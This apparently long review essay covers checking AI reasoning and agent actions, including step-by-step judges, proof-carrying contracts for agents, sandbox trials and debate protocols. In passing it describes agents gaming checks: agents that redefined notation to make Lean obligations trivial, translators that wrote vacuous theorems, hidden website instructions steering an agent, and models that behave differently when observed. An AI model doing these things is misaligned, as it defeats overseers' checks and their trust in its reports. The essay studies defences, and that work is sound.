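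Simpler methods did just as well. Saldivar and Slivinski had two other models each give every answer a single confidence score. Of the 105 highest-scoring answers from each, 97 were correct for one model and 98 for the other. When they let one of the models choose which answers to certify, it chose 148, of which 90.5% were correct.

The precision of 91.4% is a safer figure than the 100% the paper also reports, which counts disputed answers as correct. A panel of four models reviewed the nine mismatches and clearly favoured the answer key in one and Theoria in two, and rated the other six ambiguous.

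On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were correct, but did not certify 26 other correct answers. In organic chemistry, it certified only seven of 22 answers. Saldivar and Slivinski think that long chains of reactions are hard to fit into the format.

The format showed its advantage on 95 proofs in which a model had planted one error each. Here GPT-5.5 judged both the individual steps and, separately, the whole proofs:

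| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by step judges | Caught by whole-answer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Nine of the 11 additional catches were hidden premises and the other two were fabricated citations. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted that the advantage would be in these two categories. A hidden premise must either appear in the new state without a justification or be missing from a state that needs it. If it is missing, the judge still has to notice that, as with x ≠ 0, but has only one step to examine. The test did not include errors from a model trained to fool these judges.

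Saldivar and Slivinski also describe errors that don't show up in any single step. The initial state may record "at most" as "at least", and every step after that can still be valid. The meaning of a term may also shift gradually over several steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. The separate check of the initial state catches some misreadings but does not address gradual shifts in meaning. The paper does not report how many tokens Theoria uses, but it needs at least one judge call per step, while a whole-answer judge needs one call in total.

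### How small errors add up

Suppose 1% of a model's steps are wrong, and a judge accepts all the correct steps and a tenth of the wrong ones. About one accepted step in 1,000 is then wrong, which sounds reliable. But if each step is independently sound with probability 0.999, the chance that all the steps are sound is:

| Steps | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
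| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

The error rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000 for a 99% chance that 1,000 steps are all sound. These numbers show how quickly the chance of a valid proof falls as steps are added. They don't measure the accuracy of the final answer, which can be right even if a step is wrong.

If the errors are not independent, we can infer even less from the error rate for single steps. When each of 1,000 steps is sound with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them are sound is 0.999 if the errors always occur together, and 0 if exactly one step is wrong every time.

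Using several judges can reduce the error rate only to the extent that they miss different errors. In Saldivar and Slivinski's main test, the solver got 30 problems wrong. In their comparison, Theoria missed eight of these errors, and the two whole-answer judges missed eight and seven. If the three methods made mistakes independently, we would expect all three to miss the same error about 0.5 times on average. They all missed two, but these numbers are too small to show how strongly the methods' mistakes are related.

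Requiring all three methods to agree raised precision to 97.0% but reduced the number of certified answers to 67.

Lean's kernel avoids this accumulation because it applies the same fixed rules at every step. A longer proof is more likely to trigger a kernel bug, but the individual steps don't add their own risk of misjudgment.

This is also a reason to check as much as possible by program, as VeryTrace does. If a program correctly checks 900 of 1,000 steps and a model judges the other 100, the chance that all the steps are sound rises from 0.37 to 0.90, assuming the translation is right.

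### The written argument and the computation behind it

A valid argument certifies its conclusion, but not the computation the model used to reach that conclusion. Suppose a model memorized the answer to the raspberry problem, 187, during training, and then writes a correct derivation. The derivation proves the answer, even though the model did not use it to find the answer. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know how many raspberries there are.

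A valid proof may not show why a model gave its answer, which matters if people read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and proves that it is the cheapest one that meets the buyer's requirements. The proof can be correct even if the model chose that supplier because of an instruction hidden on the supplier's website. Lean would confirm the price comparison but would not reveal the instruction.

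Perrier describes a successfully typed program as a certificate of "computational faithfulness". In the supporting test, which compares the program with the model's written reasoning, at least half of the operations match in 81% of cases. But the model wrote both, so their agreement does not show how it reached the answer. Perrier accepts that the written steps may not be what produces the answer.

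The cryptographic proofs in the previous section do certify the computation, but they do not explain what reasoning it carried out.

Recent models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student at most six minutes.

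OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that learn to predict text better during pretraining can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

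## Can an agent prove each action safe before taking it?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send emails, delete files or pay bills. If it doesn't write down all its reasoning, nobody can check all of that reasoning, but a program can still check each action before it happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must attach a proof to every action it requests. The proof must show that the action keeps certain agreed conditions true. It doesn't have to explain why the agent chose the action, and a different program may write the proof.

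The idea comes from proof-carrying code, where a program's producer proves in advance that the whole program obeys a policy. An agent can't easily do that, because its next action depends on the replies it gets. So it proves one action safe, takes it, and looks at the result before choosing the next.

### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The two sides therefore agree on conditions that must hold at every moment:

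- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros of the family's money, including fees.
- The passport has gone to nobody except the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent has booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model that both sides chose in advance gives these ratings, based on photos and reviews.

A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate payment of 300 euros for the agency. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and can affect the outside world only by sending the Airlock a request to use a tool. The Airlock uses the tool only if the agent's proof is correct.

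The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no correct proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Next it books Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8. Then the agent receives an email asking it to send the passport to an address that isn't the consulate's. It tries to do so, and the Airlock refuses again. The Airlock refuses both actions because their proofs don't work, without detecting the commission or the fraud.

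Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the 300 euros to the family.

### What the agent has to prove

The statement to prove depends on three things:

- **The constraint C** is a condition on states. Here it combines the conditions on money, the passport and hotels.
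- **The tool model D** specifies which states can occur during a call to a tool, given the call's input and the state in which it starts. These include states halfway through the call and changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as new mail arriving.
- **The view v** is the part of the state that the agent can see.

A contract is active from the moment it starts until it closes. The proof obligation for a call is:

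> For every active state that satisfies C and fits v, D allows at least one state during the call, and every state D allows satisfies C.

This is the step check of an inductive invariant, limited to the one call that the agent wants to make.

The agent doesn't know the exact state, so its proof must work for every state that fits what it sees. Suppose the view showed the committed total only in steps of 100 euros, so that "1,500" could mean anything from 1,500 to 1,599. Even if the real total were 1,510, the agent could not prove that a booking for 450 euros is safe, because 1,599 + 450 = 2,049. It could prove that a booking for 400 euros is safe, because 1,599 + 400 = 1,999.

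The requirement that D allows at least one state prevents empty proofs. For example, the contract makes the agency's payment conditional on finishing the job by using a model of the payment tool that allows no states unless the rooms are booked and the visa granted. If the agent asked for the money early, "every state that D allows satisfies C" would be true simply because there were no such states. Computer scientists call a step with no outcomes a miracle, since it would guarantee any result. The requirement rules out miracles, so the agent must prove that it has done the job before it asks for the money.

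The Airlock works out the obligation itself, as the recipient does in proof-carrying code, because otherwise the agent could prove some other statement. The agent could even redefine the symbols in its file so that the obligation just means "true". According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited changes to notation in a system that accepts Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid this by writing the obligation directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

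### One booking

Suppose the agent has committed nothing so far and wants to book Hotel Aurora for 900 euros. In the tool model, the record of commitments can either stay the same during the call or gain an entry for 900 euros.

In the first case, C still holds because nothing has changed. In the second, the total is 0 + 900 = 900 euros, which is within the budget. Aurora's rating is 8, and the passport hasn't moved. So C holds in both cases, which is what the agent had to prove.

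More generally, if the agent has committed b euros and wants to commit another q, the budget part of the obligation reduces to b + q ≤ 2,000. This is almost the same as the rule in the ledger example, which allowed an order only if spent + pending + a ≤ 100. But nobody had to write this rule into the travel contract, because it follows from the budget and the model of the booking tool.

The agent could book rooms for the next two nights at 500 euros each, which would bring the total to 1,900. It could not then add a 150-euro upgrade, because the total would rise to 2,050 and exceed the limit.

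The obligation is what the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called a weakest precondition, the least strict condition that guarantees a given result. Hoare's rule for assignment produces such conditions.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule that uses the same view and models allows only calls whose obligation is true. Many such rules are stricter than necessary. For example, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within 1,800 euros, but it forbids the bookings for 900, 500 and 500.

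If the obligations are undecidable, a policy engine, a program that decides by fixed rules whether to allow a request, must reject some provably safe calls or allow unsafe ones. The Airlock only has to check proofs, so it can accept any call that the agent proves safe. The agent has the harder task of finding the proof, and it may fail even when one exists.

### While the agent is thinking

The world keeps changing while the agent works on its proof, so the Airlock runs a series of control steps in the meantime. In each step, it reads the state and then waits, corrects something or ends the contract. These steps must also preserve C, and someone has to prove this once, before the contract starts.

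So C has to be strong enough to stay true while the agent waits. A budget that counted only what hotels had already charged would be too weak, because pending charges could push the total over the limit, just as settling pending orders could break spent ≤ 100 in the ledger. The travel contract therefore counts commitments, which correspond to spent + pending.

The paper's example of a computing budget needs a less obvious condition. An agent may spend up to 100 euros on cloud computing. Its jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to five minutes to stop. If C only required a bill of at most 100 euros, the bill could reach 100 euros with the jobs still running, and the Airlock could not stop them before the bill exceeded the budget.

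A stronger condition is that the bill plus 2h is at most 100, where h is the number of minutes allowed for stopping the jobs. While the jobs run normally, h is 5, so C keeps 10 euros in reserve. When the Airlock begins to stop them, h starts to fall. After u minutes, the bill has risen by at most 2u euros and the reserve has fallen by 2u, so their sum has not risen.

The Airlock also has to account for the cost of waiting. It can safely wait another minute only if the bill is at most 88 euros, because that minute and the five minutes needed to stop could add 12 euros.

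If the state changes before the Airlock has checked a proof, the proof might no longer apply. The agent therefore proves a delayed obligation. It chooses a number n and proves that the call is safe from every state that fits its view and from every state reachable from them within n control steps. The request expires if more than n control steps have passed by the time the Airlock is ready to make the call, or if the agent has made another call in the meantime.

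Suppose the agent wants to claim the agency's payment, which requires the hotels to still be holding the rooms. One reservation expires in ten minutes, and a control step takes at most one minute. The agent can prove that the reservation will still be valid when the payment begins if n = 5, but not if n = 12. A larger n leaves more time to find and check the proof, but the proof must cover more states.

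### The guarantee and what it assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. They argue by induction over the calls and control steps. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C. The proof made in advance shows that each control step preserves C, and the agent's proof shows the same for each call.

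The result needs several assumptions, and extending it from the Airlock's records to the real world needs more:

- **Checking:** The checker accepts only proofs of true statements. The Airlock then makes exactly the call that the agent proved safe, and makes it only once.
- **Starting state:** The first control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C. The parties don't have to assume that the state is right when they sign.
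- **Tool models:** D includes every state that can really occur during a call.
- **Isolation:** The agent can affect the outside world and the Airlock's records only through the Airlock.
- **Correspondence:** The recorded state describes the world correctly, and if that description satisfies C, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

None of these assumptions depends on what the agent wants or how capable it is, so the guarantee also covers a malicious agent.

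Isolation matters because an agent with the family's card number could pay a hotel directly. The Airlock's records would then misstate the real spending unless they included the payment. To account for such payments, the models would have to allow for one at any moment, so even waiting could break the budget and the Airlock would not start the contract.

The company that runs the language model may need isolating too. If the agent sends what it sees to an outside company's servers, that company gets the information even if the Airlock checks every tool call. In the travel contract, the agent never sees the contents of the passport, so it can't send them to the company.

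To keep real charges within the budget, the Airlock has to record a limit for each payment before it asks the payment provider for, say, a virtual card with that limit. The amount charged for each payment is at most the card's limit, which is at most the recorded limit. So the total charged is at most the total committed, which C keeps within 2,000 euros. This also holds for charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

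If the Airlock recorded payments only after the provider replied, a lost reply could leave a working card with no record. The argument also depends on how strictly the provider enforces the limit. If the provider lets merchants exceed it by 5%, the Airlock must record 5% more.

A proof can show that Hotel Aurora's recorded rating is 8, but not that the hotel is good. The owner might have written the hotel's description to get a high rating from the language model.

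Someone has to justify these assumptions for every tool. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging each tool with its model and proofs so that different contracts can reuse them. A payment tool and a booking tool could come from different developers, but whoever combines them must check that using one doesn't cause changes the other's model leaves out. For example, a hotel may charge an earlier payment while the agent makes a new booking.

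The paper includes Lean versions of its proofs, but no measurements of how long agents take to find proofs or how many tasks they complete. These matter because an agent that never finds a proof is safe but useless. In the travel example every proof is one line of Lean, but these are sketches, and harder contracts could need much longer proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that future tests count completed tasks and expired requests as well as violations, so that a system can't do well by rejecting everything.

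### Pilot C

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026), who works at the company Ascendr, tested a simpler kind of action certificate in a small trial called Pilot C.

Each certificate contains an action, its input, and the states before and after it. It also contains proofs that a precondition held before the action, that a postcondition held afterwards, and that the action leads from the first state to the second. Certifying a whole run takes a chain of certificates in which the end state of each is the starting state of the next.

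These certificates cover the outcome that occurred, while a proof in Ciliberto and colleagues' system covers every outcome that the tool model allows. The difference matters when an action is irreversible, because the system can check the postcondition only after the action. If a deletion turns out to be a mistake, only the precondition check could have prevented it.

In Pilot C, GPT-5 worked on tasks such as cleaning up and reorganising files in a sandbox. It had nine tools for reading, moving and deleting files. The conditions concerned a file's location, owner and age, and how many files the agent had already deleted.

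Koomullil had planned to use malicious messages to trick GPT-5 into unsafe actions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. This tests whether the checks stop unsafe actions, not how often an agent would propose them. Koomullil compared the checks with having no checks and with a deny-list, which blocks commands that match certain patterns.

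| Method | Unsafe actions blocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 of 18 | |
| Deny-list | 5 of 18 (28%) | 11% to 50% |
| Conditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 (67%) | 44% to 89% |

The Lean checks did clearly better than the deny-list but missed the 95% target Koomullil had set beforehand. Five of the six actions that got through belonged to a series of six deletions. The limit was five, so the checks blocked only the last one. The other action moved a recently changed file, which the checks allowed because the conditions for moving files deliberately left out the file's age.

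The checks therefore enforced every condition they had, but the conditions did not cover everything Koomullil had counted as unsafe. A better proof checker would not have helped, because someone still had to write the missing conditions, which could be identified from the log.

None of the methods blocked any of the six legitimate actions that moved, deleted or changed files, but six is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that wrongly blocked 39% of such actions would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the six. This count leaves out one harmless attempt to look up information about a file outside the permitted area, which the Lean checks blocked. Koomullil's five hypotheses, set in advance, concerned blocking and the quality of the log, not whether the agent finished its tasks.

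### Records in place of proofs

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses the word "proof" for something much weaker. A certificate in this system is mostly a record that includes the proposed action, the account and destination involved, who approved the action, what the agent assumed and what happened. The system uses this information to decide whether to allow an action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it.

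Such a record can show that a manager approved a payment, which is useful if someone later asks who was responsible. It doesn't show that the payment keeps the total within the budget. The assumptions it records may also be false. For example, the agent could have noted that it had spent 1,000 euros when it had really spent 1,900.

Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, tested the system on 96 cases: 24 scenarios, each run in four types of agent software. The system chose the intended response every time, compared with 58% of the time for fixed rules and 38% for a single risk score. But Wang has not published the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test was. Wang also warns that a perfect score doesn't mean the problem is solved.

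The mean latency was 0.35 milliseconds, and 99% of cases took at most 0.72 milliseconds. These times are weak evidence of how fast proof-carrying contracts would be, because Wang's system doesn't have to find or check a mathematical proof.

Only 52% of the expected records from the agent software were present, mainly because some of the software reports actions only after they have happened, when the system can no longer stop them. Wang's certificates therefore record whether an approval could have prevented the action, which an ordinary log might not show.

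### Proofs about permissions

Another approach uses formal proof to check an agent's permissions and ordinary checks for its individual actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor compares the agent's outgoing requests with a policy. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. A separate policy prover uses formal logic to check that the permissions stay within the operator's limits.

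A solver can check whether a change to a policy grants new permissions, which is especially useful when an AI agent is making the change. Suppose a policy allows a payment if the merchant is on an approved list and the amount is at most 600 euros. While tidying up the policy, an agent accidentally replaces "and" with "or". The solver searches for a request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids, and it finds one, such as 5,000 euros to an approved merchant. If no such request existed, the change would grant no new permissions.

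AWS has a tool that compares policies written in Cedar, its policy language, in this way. The verifier in Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) can check whether a policy that an AI system has rewritten still behaves like the original.

Proofs of this kind cover all possible requests at once, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything while it works. But they establish only what the policy permits, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm. With a limit of 600 euros per payment, four payments can total 2,400 euros. To protect a budget of 2,000 euros, the policy needs a running total, and someone has to show that its rules keep that total within the budget. A proof-carrying contract leaves that work to the agent, which has to do it for each call.

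### Proving a whole plan first

ClauZ3 is a tool for agents that write small programs instead of calling tools one by one. Before a program runs, ClauZ3 proves guarantees about the whole program, such as that it will email nobody except Bob or spend at most $500 in total. The user can then approve the guarantees without reading every line of the program.

Checking the whole plan can avoid dead ends. Suppose the travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and wants to book three nights at 700 euros each. Under a proof-carrying contract, it can book the first two nights for 1,400 euros, which leaves only 600. The agent is still within budget, but the family has no room for the third night unless the agent finds a cheaper one. An attempt to prove that the whole plan costs at most 2,000 euros would have failed before the first booking.

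On the other hand, a program written in advance needs instructions for every reply it might get. If a hotel is full and the program has no instructions for that, the agent has to write a new program and prove its guarantees again. An agent that proves each action separately can look for another hotel.

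## Which errors and which properties escape step-by-step checks?

A system can have a correct proof and still fail. The specification may ask for the wrong thing, the model may leave out something important, the assumptions may be impossible to satisfy, or the checker may have a bug. Other properties are never proved because nobody knows how to state them as a condition on states.

### Bugs in verified systems

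Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These three systems keep copies of data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The proofs cover the protocol, the rules by which the servers keep their copies consistent. The search turned up 16 bugs:

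| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Many came from a wrong model of the environment the program runs in. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. The proof did not rule this out because it covered only the steps in the model, and duplicate delivery was not one of them.

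One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from the verified part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a payment might otherwise count twice. IronFleet's code did recognise repeated requests, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently.

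The other specification bug was in a test for Chapar. If a post announced a new photo, the test should have checked that the photo existed. Instead it checked again that the post was not empty, so it could never fail.

The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build software accept any program, even one that asserted something false. When the prover crashed, the output contained a normal-looking report followed by a crash message, and the build software read only the report. The prover in IronFleet's download did crash, because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. None of the tool bugs was in the code that reasons about proofs.

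The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification. In one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 555 bugs, 12 of them in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But they also give a reason to expect the difference, since a verified component can violate its proven properties only if the code has a bug and a second bug in the specification or verifier hides it.

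Most of the code where they found bugs was also short, typically a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly is practical. Their test tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool breaks the program on purpose and runs the verifier again. If the broken program passes, the specification probably doesn't cover whatever the tool broke. They also proved that under IronFleet's specification a counter could have any value after one operation, which nobody would want.

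### When an AI system writes the specification

In those projects, experts wrote the models and specifications. Now a language model may write both, along with the proof, and perhaps nobody reads the model or the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, give several examples of what can go wrong.

Researchers asked Claude to model how a database called etcd implements Raft, a published protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, the servers kept all the votes they received, while the real code replaces each old vote with the new one. Across the leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

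In another example, from FaithformBench, a step with a planted mistake assumes that 3^x = 5 and concludes that 3^(x+2) is 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. A model that translates mathematics into Lean wrote this step as a theorem about natural numbers x. But no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Because the theorem's assumption is impossible, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51, or any other number. All the specially trained translators in the study made silent corrections of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

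We can often detect an empty theorem by asking for an example that satisfies its assumptions. Proof-carrying contracts have a similar safeguard, since they require the tool model to allow at least one state. An example does not help if the theorem covers a possible situation but not the one that matters. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

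Keles adds that people used to trust verified software partly because they trusted the process around it. Reviewers examined the definitions behind seL4 and CompCert, and other researchers built on both systems, yet both still turned out to have bugs. By Keles's rough guess, AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine in the same way. Keles wants developers to say which properties of which system they have verified, and to list everything a reader has to trust.

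The best reply is that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can review, test and reuse them. If a thousand proofs use the same description of a processor, its users have many chances to find a mistake, and one correction helps them all. Tolmach and Klaus make a similar point about translating code into a model. If a conventional program translates by fixed rules, correcting a rule corrects every future translation, whereas correcting a model that Claude wrote corrects only that model. They also suggest running the model and the original program on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

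This reply works well for the specification of a processor or a programming language, which many projects share. It's much weaker for a specification that an agent wrote for one program and that nobody has read.

### Proofs about the physical world

Models are harder to get right when an AI system acts outside a computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states the required property, and a verifier that shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. In the ledger example, these were the transition system, the spending limit and the three checks.

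Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, we could not measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time identifying specific threats.

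However, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to have only enough detail for the specification and the intended use. Where feasible, it should also allow for more than can really happen.

Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within 20 metres. If its brakes can produce a force of at least 0.4 times its weight, as they might on a wet road, it can safely drive at 45 kilometres an hour. On ice the force may be only 0.1 times its weight, which lowers the limit to about 23 kilometres an hour. If the world model allows for any braking force of at least 0.1 times the robot's weight, the proof is valid on both wet roads and ice, without a detailed model of ice. But the robot then has to drive at half speed all year, unless it can reliably detect ice.

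A proof can still be possible when the science is incomplete, if someone knows a safe limit for whatever the model leaves out. Engineers can also design new systems to be easy to verify, for example by giving a robot a speed limiter that works independently of its AI. But for some dangers nobody knows such a limit. We can't put a number on how harmful an unfamiliar DNA sequence might be, and treating every unfamiliar sequence as deadly would rule out most biological research.

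Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, complained of widespread misunderstanding and scepticism about such proofs. The large proofs of 2026 have not settled the matter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind proved properties of software using models of a processor, which, unlike a city or a human body, is designed by its manufacturer to follow published rules.

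### Proofs about a neural network

A neural network's weights determine what it computes, so an accurate model is available. The difficulty is the length of the proof.

Gross and colleagues studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once and assume the worst about the differences between them.

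Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs, shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy, but the loss was smaller when the proof relied on a faithful explanation of how the network works. Roughly, these networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore separately bound how strongly attention favours the largest number and how reliably the network copies it.

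Every such explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights that have no known pattern, so the proof has to assume that they all do as much damage as possible. These worst cases add up, and Gross and colleagues considered this a central obstacle to applying the method more widely.

A later study, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), examined networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These networks were still tiny, and both tasks had an exact definition of a correct answer.

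### Properties without an agreed definition

To prove that an assistant is always honest, we would need a condition that is true in exactly the states where it is honest. Anyone can check spent ≤ 100 by looking at the ledger's state. But if honesty means saying what one believes, checking the condition requires identifying the assistant's beliefs from its weights and calculations, and researchers have no agreed way to do that. Helpfulness depends on what the user wants, which may not be in the assistant's state.

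We could use a substitute, such as "another model rates every answer as honest", as the travel contract did with its hotel ratings. The proof would then be about the ratings, and an assistant could satisfy the substitute by giving dishonest answers that the other model rates as honest.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly. That alone is weak evidence against verification, because deciding whether a SAT formula has a solution is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large formulas.

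The property "The assistant behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it" is easier to state. It compares runs, so it is a hyperproperty. In principle, we can check it by giving two copies of the system the same task, observing only one, and verifying that their actions match.

If the assistant could learn whether it is being observed only from a variable called `observed`, proving that no step reads that variable would be enough. But a language model may also guess from an odd company name, an unrealistic date or a task that resembles a well-known test. To state the property precisely, someone has to decide which pairs of inputs describe the same task and differ only in such clues. The proof would not cover any clue that person overlooked.

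### Arguments with a false step that nobody can find

People can often judge individual cases of a property that nobody can define. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using this ability in debates between AI systems. Two systems argue about an answer and split the disputed claim into smaller ones. They then pick one of these and split it again, until a person can judge the claim that remains. The person sees only a small part of the argument, so the method relies on the honest debater to lead the debate to a false step.

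Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how this failed when they tested debate with people in both roles. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors smaller than itself picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. There is no such factor below X.
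2. There is no such factor above X.

We know at least one claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But if the honest debater could always tell which claim to attack, they could find a factor by repeating this. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might persuade the judge to be suspicious of an argument that depends on factoring. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these were harder to tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that this claim implies the answer,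 and then repeats the procedure. The debater doesn't need to know which of the resulting claims are false.

Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Checking all 1,000 would find it but make the debate unnecessary. Lean's kernel checks every step, so an obfuscated argument can't get past it. The problem arises when each step takes a lot of human effort to judge, or when an argument is too long to write out.

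### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. In each round:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and may say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

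Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error. In the last round, a human judges what is true. In earlier rounds, the score depends on whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one.

Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high doesn't help her either. Alice therefore gets no advantage from an argument whose mistake she can't find herself.

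But suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob wants to deny the main claim. He can say that exactly one of them is false and again give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice knows he is wrong about the main claim, but his error on any subclaim she picks is only 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, it would be 0.001.

Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, those errors change the main answer with probability at most ρ · ε, so an argument with a small ρ is robust.

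For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion. The table compares two versions of this argument with a proof in which every step must be right:

| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 | 2% | 50 |
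| A proof with 1,000 necessary steps | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A step-by-step certificate is the least stable kind of argument, because a single false step can overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

They prove that, under their protocol, an honest Alice can secure a positive average score if she has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly. The protocol may still reject a correct argument that is unstable. They also prove that a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average over many questions, even from an unstable argument, if Bob responds well to her strategy.

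In the second result, Bob may need more computation than Alice. With q subclaims per round, the bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which grows eightfold with each additional subclaim. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake.

### A simpler protocol and a first test

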